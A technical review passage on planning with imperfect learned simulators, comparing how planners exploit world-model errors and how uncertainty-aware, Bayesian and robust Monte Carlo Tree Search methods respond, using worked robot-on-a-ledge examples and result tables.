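Researchers in robotics often call a learned simulator a "world model". With the image-based models described earlier, the planner looks for actions whose predicted result resembles an image of the goal. Unlike MuZero, most of these planners have no policy prior, so there is little to keep them near actions seen in training.

Tian and colleagues also compared pairs of candidate plans partway through the search on the task of getting through a door in a wall, where longer searches made plans worse. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of the predicted difference between two plans also appeared when the researchers carried out both plans. After 20 rounds only 44% did, so the planner was choosing largely based on model error.

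The model's predicted outcomes distinguished failed plans from successful ones barely better than chance, because the search had already optimised every plan to look successful. Keeping each action within the range of the training data reduced the share of solved problems that the search later lost from 52% to 37% on the wall task, but left it at 16% on a cube-moving task. There, the individual actions were ordinary, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

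Tian and colleagues propose a "round-trip check", in which a small extra network estimates the movement that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the estimate differs from the planned movement, the planner penalises the plan. With the check, success rose from 39% to 76% on the wall task and from 64% to 79% on the cube task, without retraining the world model. The check did not significantly improve success for planners that rarely lost good plans, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. The check may also be exploitable, since doubling the length of the search on the wall task lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%.

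Some failures that look like model error come from the way the planner scores its predictions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested world models on simulated robot-arm tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps. With a five-step lookahead, the models reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets up to five to ten steps away. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range.

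They then replaced the learned model with the exact simulator and kept the five-step lookahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was twenty steps away, almost the same as the 40% with the learned model. The planner scored each plan by how close it came to the target, but good actions sometimes lead away from the target at first, for example when a gripper has to move around an object before grasping it. A better world model would not fix this evaluation error.

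For distant goals, success rose from 30% with five-step planning and regular replanning to 47% when the planner looked as far as the goal. This is compatible with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that short horizons suit inaccurate models, because the best horizon depends on which error is larger. Here, the short-range score was so poor that a longer prediction was worth its extra error. The planner did best, with 76% success, when it was given nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration.

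Alrasheed and colleagues also combined a world model with a separate policy that proposes actions from camera images and instructions. The policy suggested eight options and the world model chose among them, which raised the success rate from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks. Like MuZero's prior, the policy limits the choice to plausible actions, so the world model has fewer chances to select a strange one.

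### Training the model for the planner

One remedy for exploited errors is to let the planner find them, see what really happens, and add the results to the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a planner that uses the model's derivatives to improve a whole action sequence in small steps. With the original model, this planner reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the true distance.

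They compared the remedy with adversarial training, which needs no new trips. For each recorded step, this method finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. The table gives the success rates on three tasks, with the sampling-based cross-entropy method on the original model for comparison:

| Planner and model | Block pushing | Maze | Wall |
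|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner, original model | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Gradient planner, model retrained on its plans | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Gradient planner, adversarially trained model | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues think the gradient planner got stuck in irregularities in the model's predictions, which adversarial training smoothed out and additional data did not. Smoothing may have a drawback, because it trains the model to treat small changes to a state or action as if they made no difference. That is usually true when pushing a block, but a few centimetres can matter on a ledge. In their tests, performance fell when the allowed changes were too large.

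They also found almost no gap between predicted and true outcomes for the cross-entropy method in the maze, and suggest that the method is more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues found that the cross-entropy method lost no solved problems in a maze with the same type of world model, but lost about half of its solved problems on the wall task. A planner that is safe from exploitation on one task may therefore not be safe on another.

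### The most likely model and the most useful one

The usual way to train a simulator is to choose the model that makes the recorded data most likely. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that this can be the wrong aim when no available model matches the real environment exactly. The model chosen this way fits the data well on average, but a planner may concentrate on the few places where it fits badly.

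Suppose the hillside has a dry ledge with a slip probability of 1% per step and a wet one with 5%, but the simulator can use only one slip probability for both. If 99% of the recorded steps come from the dry ledge, the value that best fits the data is about 1.04%. Both ledges then appear worth 15.1, so the robot chooses a ledge over the long route, which is worth 10. If it picks between the ledges at random, it averages only 6.5. A slip probability of 2.9% fits the data worse but gives both ledges a value of about 6.5, so the robot correctly takes the long route.

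Dann and colleagues therefore choose the model with the smallest worst-case error in value:

minimise over models: the maximum over policies of |V − V̂|

This is close to requiring approximate value equivalence across all policies of interest, whereas MuZero's training covers only the current policy. In the example, the largest error is about 17.4 when the simulator uses the most likely slip probability and 8.8 when it uses 2.9%. The 2.9% simulator is still wrong about both ledges, and the most likely model would be better if the robot would only meet the dry ledge. So the argument depends on the planner being able to reach places that are rare in the data.

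Checking every policy is impractical, so they train a second agent whose reward in the real environment is the model's prediction error. It learns to go where the simulator is most wrong, and the data it collects there improve the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest error in value for any policy is at most

γ × L × E

where E is the highest total prediction error that such an agent could collect, and L measures how sharply the simulator's values can change between neighbouring states.

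The first test used a simulated world with a wall, a narrow gap and a strong wind near the gap. Data from random movements gave a poor model of the wind, but the method detected this and collected more data in the windy area. On five control tasks, it then reduced prediction error in regions with abrupt effects, such as ground contact, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training on the initial data. On one of these tasks, a pendulum, error in the sensitive regions fell by more than half while the average error increased, so a conventional accuracy test would have ranked the less useful model higher.

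In another experiment, policies trained entirely inside the new method's finished simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while policies trained inside a standard simulator failed on three. The standard method also collected its data differently, by pursuing reward instead of model error, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new training objective and how much from better data.

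Dann and colleagues used policy learning instead of tree search, but a tree search could use the improved simulator too. The main difficulty for safety is collecting the data. In these experiments the "real" environment was also a physics program, where a crash does no damage. On an actual hillside, an agent that seeks out the simulator's worst errors would have to walk onto the windy ledge to measure the wind.

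## Steering the search away from doubtful predictions

A robot that can't safely measure the wind on a ledge can still plan around that ledge if it can detect that its simulator is unreliable there. Several versions of Monte Carlo Tree Search estimate how doubtful each prediction is and rely less on branches that depend on doubtful ones. This works well when the estimates are good, but they tend to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where the planner needs them most.

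### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the planner has too little data (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose one robot has recorded 1 slip in 100 steps on a ledge, and another has recorded 100 slips in 10,000 steps. Both estimate the slip probability at 1%, but the standard error is about 1 percentage point for the first robot and 0.1 points for the second. A true rate of 3% is still plausible given the first robot's data, but not given the second's.

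More data reduces uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but not uncertainty that comes from randomness. A planner that treats randomness as a lack of knowledge will avoid risks whose odds are already known, or keep collecting data that can't help. If it treats a lack of knowledge as randomness, it will use rough guesses as if they were measured odds.

### Changing the four steps of the search

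Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, assume that the planner has a fixed, partly wrong simulator and an estimate U of how wrong it is for each action in each state. Their method, Uncertainty Adapted MCTS, changes every step of the search:

1. Selection: the exploration bonus shrinks for doubtful actions.
2. Expansion: when the search adds a node's actions to the tree, it usually leaves one out. The more doubtful an action is, the more likely it is to be the one left out.
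3. Simulation: the search runs several rollouts from a new node and gives more weight to those that pass through less doubtful predictions.
4. Backpropagation: before adding a result to a node's total, the search multiplies it by a weight, which is smaller for more doubtful nodes.

The selection score becomes

mean value + c × √(ln N / n) × (1 − α)

where α is the action's share of the doubt at that node:

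α = e^(U/τ) / (sum of e^(U/τ) over all actions at the node)

The setting τ controls how strongly the search reacts to differences in U. In the earlier example with three actions, ordinary UCT tried C next because C had few visits. If C's predictions are doubtful and the shares are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the search tries B instead:

| Action | Mean value | Bonus | Share of doubt | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
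|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.50 |

With τ = 0.1, these shares result if C's uncertainty is 0.29 higher than that of the other two. With τ = 10, the same difference would give almost equal shares.

The formula has some weaknesses for safety. The shares only compare actions at the same node, so the selection score does not show when the whole node is doubtful. Three equally doubtful actions get a third each, just as three equally reliable ones would. The adjustment also does not change the mean value. If the simulator wrongly gave C a mean of 0.95, C's adjusted score would be about 1.05 and the search would still choose it.

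The backpropagation step counters this by shrinking C's total, which works when rewards are never negative, as in the games Kohankhaki and colleagues used. With negative rewards, the published pseudocode would have the opposite effect, making the doubtful action look safer than it is. In the three-action example, C's weight in this step would be about 0.03, so a 100-point penalty for a fall would count as only 3 points.

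Kohankhaki and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, the adjusted selection rule has a tighter bound on its losses than the ordinary rule if the planner knows how large each action's error is. But one term of the bound is infinite if the simulator ranks the wrong action first, so the proof is of little use in the most worrying case.

### Tests on altered arcade games

The main tests used simplified versions of three Atari games on a 10×10 grid. The researchers changed the rules of each game but not the simulator, so the planner was still searching the original game. In one set of tests, they gave the adapted search the true uncertainty, so it knew exactly where the simulator was wrong. In another, a neural network learned the uncertainty by comparing predictions with what happened during play.

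| Game | Secret change | Adapted search, true uncertainty | Adapted search, learned uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Firing fails in 5 of 10 columns | Better than search with the true rules | Better than search with the true rules |
| Freeway | Standing still moves the player forward in 6 of 10 rows | 0.9 out of 1 | Better than search with the wrong rules, far below search with the true ones |
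| Breakout | The ball passes through the paddle in 2 of 10 columns | Almost as good as search with the true rules | Better than search with the wrong rules, but clearly worse than with true uncertainty |

In Space Invaders, ordinary search averaged 18.4 points with the true rules and 16.3 with the wrong ones. The adapted search, given the true uncertainty, averaged 23.8 out of a possible 24.

Surprisingly, a planner with a wrong simulator beat one with an exact simulator. Kohankhaki and colleagues explain that the doubtful states were also poor ones, since a player who can't fire can't score. Avoiding doubtful states therefore also meant avoiding bad positions. Ordinary search had to discover these positions by simulation, and with only ten simulations per move, it still had plenty of search error that this guidance could correct.

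This advantage may not carry over to other problems. If the simulator were wrong about the five best columns, the same method would steer the player away from them. Freeway suits the method less well because the player has to cross the altered rows to reach the goal. In Breakout, the adapted search didn't outperform search with the true rules, even with the true uncertainty.

Searching more did not solve the original problem. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Model Uncertainty* (Aghakasiri, 2022), the thesis behind the method, tested ordinary search with the wrong rules. In Space Invaders, the search stopped improving after 10 simulations per move, and in Breakout more simulations never helped. Scoring the search's leaves with a value network trained on real play helped, but in both games the same network did better without search. Accurate scores can't fully compensate when the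 simulator leads the search to the wrong states.

Learning the uncertainty was hardest in Breakout. In the thesis experiments, ordinary search with the wrong rules collected the training data, and it averaged only 1.33 points per game. Less than 20% of the data was unique, compared with over 90% in the other two games. The player lost so quickly, and in such similar ways, that the data covered little of the game. A worse simulator may therefore make it harder to collect the data that would show where it is wrong.

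Learning where a simulator is wrong can be easier than correcting it. In Space Invaders, a corrected simulator has to predict 306 numbers for each next state, whereas the uncertainty is a single number. Kohankhaki and colleagues tested this in a small maze with two routes, one blocked by a wall that was missing from the simulator. A linear model of the uncertainty was enough for the adapted search to find the open route, but the planner never reached the goal when it used a linear model of the maze itself.

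They also tested a maze in which the only open route crossed a slippery cell that the simulator didn't include. The adapted search still found the goal, which they take as evidence that it doesn't ignore doubtful routes. However, this test used τ = 10, at which the search never leaves out an action and gives all actions fairly similar weights. At τ = 0.1, the setting used for the games with true uncertainty, the search leaves out an action in 99% of the cases where it expands a node with any doubtful action.

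All of these environments are deterministic, which matters because the researchers measure uncertainty as the squared difference between the predicted next state and the real one. If outcomes involve chance, this measure counts randomness as simulator error. A perfect simulator of a coin toss would differ from the real coin half the time, so the method would treat it as very unreliable.

### Carrying doubt up the tree

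A prediction three steps ahead can make an action at the root doubtful even if the next step is certain. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, therefore pass uncertainty up the tree along with value. The search starts with the variance of the value estimate at the leaf, and at each step back towards the root it calculates

variance here = variance of the predicted reward + γ² × variance one step later

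With γ = 0.9 and exactly known rewards, a standard deviation of 10 at a leaf three steps down contributes about 7.3 at the root. For each action, the search then averages these standard deviations over all the simulations that took it. Running more simulations does not by itself shrink the average. The simulations all use the same networks and may share the same error, so they are not independent evidence.

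The average, σ, enters the selection score with a weight β:

mean value + β × σ + exploration bonus

Suppose σ is 0.4 for C and zero for A and B. With β = −1, C's score falls from 1.35 to 0.95, and the search tries B. With β = +1, C's score rises from 1.35 to 1.75, and the search favors C even more. This adjustment doesn't shrink as the search visits C more often, unlike the one in Uncertainty Adapted MCTS.

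Oren and colleagues tested only positive values of β, which make the program explore where its predictions are uncertain. One test was Deep Sea, a grid where the program moves left or right as it descends and must go right every time to reach the main reward. In a grid 40 rows deep, random moves would succeed roughly once in a trillion attempts. The new search solved grids that ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero could not solve in a reasonable time. It also needed far fewer attempts to write a correct program in a very simple programming language.

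The paper proposes negative values of β to avoid overestimates but does not test them. Its results are good evidence that the search can identify where the model lacks knowledge in these tasks, but they don't show that avoiding those areas leads to safer decisions.

### Planning over several possible environments

A planner can also include its uncertainty about the environment in the planning problem. In Bayesian planning, it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates these probabilities from what it observes to form its belief. It then looks for the plan with the best average result across the possible environments, taking into account what it will learn while acting.

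Suppose the robot's belief is that the ledge is dry with probability 80%, with a 1% chance of slipping per step, and wet with probability 20%, with a 5% chance. The short route is worth 15.3 if the ledge is dry and −2.3 if it is wet, so its average value is 11.8. This is better than the 10 for the long route. But suppose the robot can first test the rock with a pole from safe ground, at a cost of 0.5:

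| Plan | Average reward | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 10 | 0% |
| Take the ledge | 11.8 | 6.9% |
| Test the rock, then take the ledge only if it is dry | 13.7 | 3.2% |

A planner that avoids all uncertain predictions would choose the long route. A planner that replaced both slip rates with their average would not test the rock, because it would keep using that average whatever the test showed. The Bayesian planner chooses the test because the result can change what it does next. However, it still maximises the average reward, so it would need a separate limit to keep the chance of a fall below 1%.

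Exact Bayesian planning is usually impractical, because every possible sequence of observations leads to a different belief. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) made it manageable with tree search. Before each simulation, the program draws one possible environment at random from its current belief and uses it for the whole simulation. On the hillside, about four in five simulations would take place on a dry ledge and one in five on a wet one.

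Each node in the tree stands for a whole history of actions and results. Simulations that reach a history with many slips come mostly from slippery environments, so the averages at that node already reflect the updated belief. The program doesn't have to recalculate the belief during a simulation, which saves a lot of computation. It also fills in an environment's details only when the simulation needs them.

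The program earned the highest average reward on all four standard test problems. On a 10×10 grid, it averaged 32.7 against 21.8 for the next best method. Guez and colleagues also prove that, with enough simulations, its value estimates come arbitrarily close to those of the best possible plan given the prior.

The guarantee depends on that prior. If the robot gives zero probability to an icy ledge with a 20% chance of slipping, no observation will raise that probability above zero. Learning can also be slow, since the robot would need 78 safe steps in a row to lower its probability that the ledge is wet from 20% to 1%. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that work of this kind commonly covers uncertainty about what actions do but not about rewards. If −100 were the wrong score for a fall, such methods would not correct it.

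Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. They train several neural-network models on the same recordings and give each the same starting probability. After every step, the models that predicted it better gain probability. On 10 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots, this gave more accurate predictions than keeping the probabilities equal.

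The planner also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the models disagree about an action's value. The full method averaged 80.3 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 76.5 for the best competing method. The average fell without the penalty, so updating the belief alone did not stop the program from exploiting errors in the models.

This method uses search only during training. The finished program chooses actions with a policy network alone, so the scores don't show how well the search would protect a robot while it was choosing actions. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor, where it followed its targets more closely than a version without tree search. But a learned model simulated the reactor, and the test can't reveal errors in that model.

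### When the environment changes

A simulator can become wrong when the world changes. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) gives the example of a city whose emergency services have learned a good dispatch policy but then face unexpected congestion. They can't wait for a new policy before sending the next ambulance, but if they have an up-to-date simulator, they can combine the old policy with a fresh search. An earlier version of the method, in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), balanced a pole on a cart better than the old policy alone after several changes to the environment, and it used far fewer simulations than plain MCTS.

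*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, in which the planner learns that something has changed but not what. Its method, ADA-MCTS, gradually trains a new model on what it observes. It estimates uncertainty from limited knowledge separately for each state and action, and uncertainty from randomness across the environment as a whole. Where the new model is still too uncertain compared with the old one, the search assumes the worst of the possible next states. Elsewhere it plans normally with the new model.

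They tested it in small grid worlds where the agent originally moved in its intended direction 70% of the time. The table compares average rewards after the change with those of plain MCTS using its estimate of the old environment:

| Task | Chance of moving as intended after the change | Plain MCTS | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking beside a cliff | 40% | −0.52 | 0.78 |
| Walking beside a cliff | 100% | 0.95 | 0.69 |
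| Frozen lake with holes | 40% | −0.89 | 0.43 |
| Frozen lake with holes | 100% | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Bridge with no safe route | 40% | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| Bridge with no safe route | 100% | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Caution helped greatly when the ground became more slippery and a safe route existed. When the ground stopped being slippery, caution made the agent give up reward without any benefit. It made little difference on the slippery bridge, because every route was dangerous. Much of the benefit seems to come from caution itself, since a version that was always cautious and never learned also did much better than plain MCTS on the slippery cliff and lake.

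Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that no method was best on every task in *NS-Gym*, a benchmark from a team that overlaps with the earlier study's. ADA-MCTS did best on the most slippery frozen lake, but in one cliff task it averaged −524, compared with −774 for plain MCTS and +64 for AlphaZero. The scoring differed from the earlier study's, and the planners received no warning of the change in the environment, although ADA-MCTS was designed to receive one.

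Accurate information could matter more than the choice of method. When the mass of the pole on the cart kept changing, plain MCTS scored 149 if it was not notified of the changes and 703 if it was. Keplinger and colleagues report that notification generally helped most methods, and they stress the importance of updating the planner's model quickly.

Some work on changing environments aims at speed rather than safety. Zhang and Lan (2025), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks*, reuse value estimates from earlier tasks to rule out poor actions sooner. The search relies less on an old estimate when the tasks are less similar or the estimate is based on fewer visits. Their method reached the best rewards three to four times faster than the alternatives, but they did not test whether it avoided accidents.

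### Knowing where the simulator is wrong

All of these methods need a way to tell where the simulator is unreliable. The usual estimators learn from data, so they have the same gaps as the simulator. Because their estimator may be wrong outside its training data, Oren and colleagues add a measure of how new a state is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all of their models may predict poorly in some regions, so they add a penalty for disagreement.

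Like MuZero's policy prior, these safeguards can miss a change in the weather. If the robot knows the ledge only from dry days and has no sensor for moisture, a measure of newness won't flag the ledge when it is wet. All the models learned from the same dry crossings, so they all predict a 1% chance of slipping, and the penalty for disagreement is close to zero. ADA-MCTS would be cautious only if a separate detector had already detected the change.

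A planner that subtracts a penalty for doubt will favour actions that look good and have a small penalty, including those whose penalty is small by mistake. This is the optimizer's curse applied to the uncertainty estimates, and searching harder can make it worse. Planners that penalise doubt are still likely to do better than planners that ignore it, but a small penalty is weak evidence that an action is safe.

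Avoiding doubtful actions also prevents the planner from learning about them. Aghakasiri notes that exploring may reveal a better policy but can have serious consequences for a physical robot, while avoiding doubtful actions is safer but will probably miss the best policy if the simulator doesn't contain it.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much caution is best. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained Bayesian agents from recordings with no explicit penalty for doubtful predictions. In a simple test with poor recordings, these agents did well while cautious methods failed, presumably because staying close to the recordings meant repeating bad choices. On standard benchmarks the agents were competitive with the leading cautious methods, whereas Chen and colleagues' scores fell when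 they removed their penalty. The length of the simulated futures may explain part of the difference. Ni and colleagues needed futures of several hundred steps to keep the agent from overestimating its rewards, while Chen and colleagues deliberately kept theirs short.

These benchmarks don't account for the harm that real accidents cause. On a real hillside, the best choice is often a simple test, such as using the pole, that lets the robot learn about the ledge without going onto it. If no such test exists, someone has to decide how much risk to accept to get the information.

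## Planning for the worst plausible simulator

A planner can consider a range of simulators and choose the action that does best under the least favourable one. Engineers first have to state how wrong the simulator might be, for example that the slip rate on the ledge is at most 3%. If they are right, the planner can guarantee a minimum average reward. Since 2021, researchers have built this idea into several versions of tree search. The proofs are useful, but the researchers tested these versions on small problems, and in the most favourable tests they knew how wrong the simulator was.

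### The robust backup

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, the collection of simulators the planner treats as possible. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst simulator in the set, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game in which the agent picks the actions and an opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities from the set.

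An ordinary planner, also called a nominal planner, averages what follows an action using its simulator's odds. A robust planner uses the worst average that the set allows:

reward + γ × (minimum over P in the set of Σ P(s′) V(s′))

Suppose the robot's simulator has a slip rate of 1% per step, and the uncertainty set contains every rate up to 3%. Falling is always worse than continuing, so nature always picks 3%. Working backwards from the end of the ledge gives:

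| Steps left | Calculation | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 100 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 0.97 × 16.4 − 0.03 × 100 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 0.97 × 12.9 − 0.03 × 100 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.97 × 9.5 − 0.03 × 100 | 6.2 |

The long route is worth 10 points, so the robot takes it. If the simulator is accurate, the robot averages 5.3 points less per trip than it would on the short route. If the real slip rate is 5%, it averages 12.3 points more.

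Suppose the set includes slip rates only up to 2%. The short route then has a robust value of 10.7, and the robot takes it. At a real slip rate of 5%, the route is worth −2.3, 13 points below the supposed minimum. The guarantee holds only if the set contains the real environment. The set that went up to 3% didn't contain it either, and the robot chose correctly only because it rejects the short route once the set extends past about 2.15%.

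Even when the set of plausible simulators is right, the robust value is an average over possible outcomes, so limiting the chance of a fall requires a separate rule.

### Where the set comes from

Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, suggest basing the size of the set on statistical confidence intervals or knowledge of the problem. The two robots in the previous section both estimated a slip rate of 1%, one from 100 recorded steps and the other from 10,000. A standard 95% upper limit on that rate is about 4.7% for the first and 1.2% for the second. The first robot therefore avoids the ledge, while the second values it at about 14 and takes it.

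This is sensible if the weather stays the same. If both robots recorded only dry days, more data makes the interval narrower but brings it no closer to the slip rate on wet rock. To cover wet days, somebody has to widen the set for a reason that isn't in the data.

### Measuring the distance between simulators

With only two outcomes, a range of slip rates defines the set. When there are many possible next states, researchers usually include every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the simulator's prediction.

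Total-variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. A slip rate of 3% instead of 1% is a distance of 0.02. As Suilen and colleagues explain, the worst case is easy to find by sorting the next states by value, then moving as much probability as the radius allows from the best ones to the worst. For example, if an action leads to values of 20, 10 and 0 with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its average is 16. With a radius of 0.1, moving 0.1 from the best outcome to the worst lowers the average to 14.

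Total variation ignores how far probability moves between states, which can produce absurd plans. Suppose the engineers apply a radius of 0.02 to the whole hillside and let nature move probability to any state. Nature can then add a 2% chance of a fatal fall to every step of the long route, even though that route has no drop. Even if the long route has only four steps, its robust value is 1.5. The ledge is worth 6.2, so the planner sends the robot along the ledge, despite being designed for caution.

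One solution is to let nature change the odds only of outcomes that are already possible in the simulator. The long route is then safe again, but the robust planner can't account for a danger that the simulator leaves out.

Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. If neighbouring cells of a grid are one unit apart, a radius of 0.2 allows simulators in which the agent lands one cell off course 20% of the time, or four cells off course 5% of the time. If the drop is one metre from the ledge and ten metres from the long route, a radius that adds 2 percentage points to the slip rate on the ledge adds only 0.2 points on the long route. The long route is then worth 9.1 and the robot takes it. Wasserstein distance seems to describe many physical errors better, but it depends on a sensible measure of distance between states, which is harder to define for an emergency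 service than for a hillside.

### Letting every step go wrong separately

Almost all robust planners assume that the simulator's errors can vary independently for each action in each state, an assumption called rectangularity. This allows the planner to find the worst case one step at a time, as in the table above, but that worst case can combine errors that could never occur together.

Suppose the ledge bends, so that a west wind raises the slip rate from 1% to 3% on the first two steps and an east wind does the same on the last two. The wind doesn't change during a trip. In the worst case that can occur, two steps have a rate of 3% and two have 1%, so the ledge is worth 10.7 and the robot should take it. A planner that assumes the worst rate for each step separately uses 3% on all four, values the ledge at 6.2 and takes the long route.

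Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that for general uncertainty sets, even checking whether a given policy's worst-case value falls below some threshold is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and one probably doesn't exist. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating the worst case is also NP-hard. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), step-by-step calculation works in general only if nature chooses independently for each state, or for each state and action.

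The choice between those two versions affects how much reward the agent can guarantee. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, any change in a single unknown probability that helps one action hurts the other. The agent can guarantee a reward of 55 if nature chooses the probability after seeing the agent's action, and 75 if nature has to choose first. The tree-search methods below use the more pessimistic version.

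Rectangularity also removes the benefit of learning. One of Grand-Clément's examples works like a pair of levers, where one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. A planner that remembers the first result can get the reward in every later round, while one without memory can guarantee only half the rewards, by choosing at random. But if nature chooses separately for each lever, it can make both give 0, so the guaranteed reward is zero and there is nothing to learn. For the same reason, a robust planner of this kind would never give up any reward to test the rock with a pole, unless its designers specified a narrower set for the ledge after a dry result.

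Ou and Bi's (2024) review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describes the same trade-off between tractability and conservatism. An early tree planner, presented in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2019), avoids it by considering only a short list of models. The planner runs each sequence of actions in every model and scores the sequence by its worst total, so the worst case uses one model throughout. But the method assumes that each model is deterministic, so it can't handle random slips.

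### Building the worst case into tree search

The simplest approach is to alternate between searching and changing the simulator to make outcomes worse. *Robust Online Planning with Imperfect Models* (Rostov and Kaisers, 2021) describes a version called rMCTS. The program runs a batch of ordinary simulations and estimates the value of each state it has visited. It then finds the transition probabilities in the set that are worst given those values, and uses them for the next batch. A second version adjusts the probabilities slightly after every simulation, which avoids solving the full worst-case problem each time.

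The program can only look for the worst case among states in its tree, which Rostov and Kaisers call local robustness. If the search hasn't yet found the drop beside a path, its worst case can't include the robot falling into it. They don't prove that the method converges, but in two small grid worlds it found the same policy as an exact robust calculation.

Robust-Power-UCT, from Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, puts the worst case into every backup. For each action, the program counts how often each next state has followed, places an uncertainty set around those frequencies and uses the worst average in the set. It can treat rewards in the same way. To combine the actions at a node, it uses a power mean,

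(Σ share of visits × value^p)^(1/p)

which is the plain average when p = 1 and moves towards the best action's value as p grows.

Dam and colleagues prove that the expected error of the root's robust value shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of simulations, the same rate that Shah and colleagues proved for non-robust search. Dam and colleagues can't determine how the omitted constant factor depends on the number of states and actions or the depth of the tree.

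Shazman and colleagues start from Sparse Sampling, which predates MCTS and doesn't favour promising branches. It samples a fixed number of next states for every action, then repeats this from each of those states to a fixed depth. Their robust version assumes that rewards are never negative and that the worst-case simulator can move probability from any state to a "fail state" worth zero. In effect, with 50 samples and a total-variation radius of 0.1, the planner replaces the five best results with zeros and averages all 50.

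They prove that with enough samples and depth, the resulting policy comes as close as desired to the best robust value, however many states there are. But with four actions, a radius of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, the theorem's formula requires a depth of 230 and more than 2 trillion samples of each action. Their tests on a grid used a depth of 3 and 50 samples, which already makes about 8 million branches. The theorem therefore gives little information about how close the method gets in practice.

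CAR-MCTS, from *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026), gives guarantees that apply to the search done so far. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the robust value of each action. For outcomes the search has sampled, it uses their calculated values. For the rest, it adds up their probability and assumes the lowest possible reward for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound.

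This helps with rare accidents. After fifty simulated trips along the ledge without a fall, an ordinary planner would put the risk at zero. CAR-MCTS would still have 1% of the probability at each step unaccounted for, or 3% under the worst simulator in the set, and its lower bound would assume that this share leads to disaster. The program needs the simulator's actual probabilities to do this, so a learned model that only produces samples would not be enough.

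The search always explores the action with the highest upper bound. The program discards any action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. Once one action's lower bound exceeds every other action's upper bound, the program has proved that this action is the best and can stop. Massas and Indelman found that with 100 to 200 simulations, the program often proved which action was best in about half of decisions. With 500 to 1,000, it did so almost every time in many of the settings they tried.

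The bounds hold with certainty, not just with high probability, but only for the robust value over the chosen set and number of steps ahead. If the real slip rate lies outside that set, or the danger lies beyond those steps, CAR-MCTS can certify a bad action.

### What caution costs and what it gains

Rostov and Kaisers measured both sides of the trade in Lava World, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. They used a Wasserstein radius of 0.2 and averaged the discounted return over 10,000 runs:

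| Real environment | Ordinary MCTS | rMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the simulator | 0.698 | 0.626 |
| Worst environment in the set | 0.21–0.22 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Simulator's odds with random errors added | 0.575 | 0.574–0.575 |
| Some of the lava moved to new cells | 0.340 | 0.63–0.64 |

When the simulator was right, the robust planner's average return was about 10% lower than the standard planner's, but in the worst case its return was over 40% higher. When the simulator's errors were random, the two planners had the same average return, but the robust planner's returns varied only about half as much. This is expected because random errors are rarely the worst ones, and a planner that stays away from the lava has fewer very bad trips.

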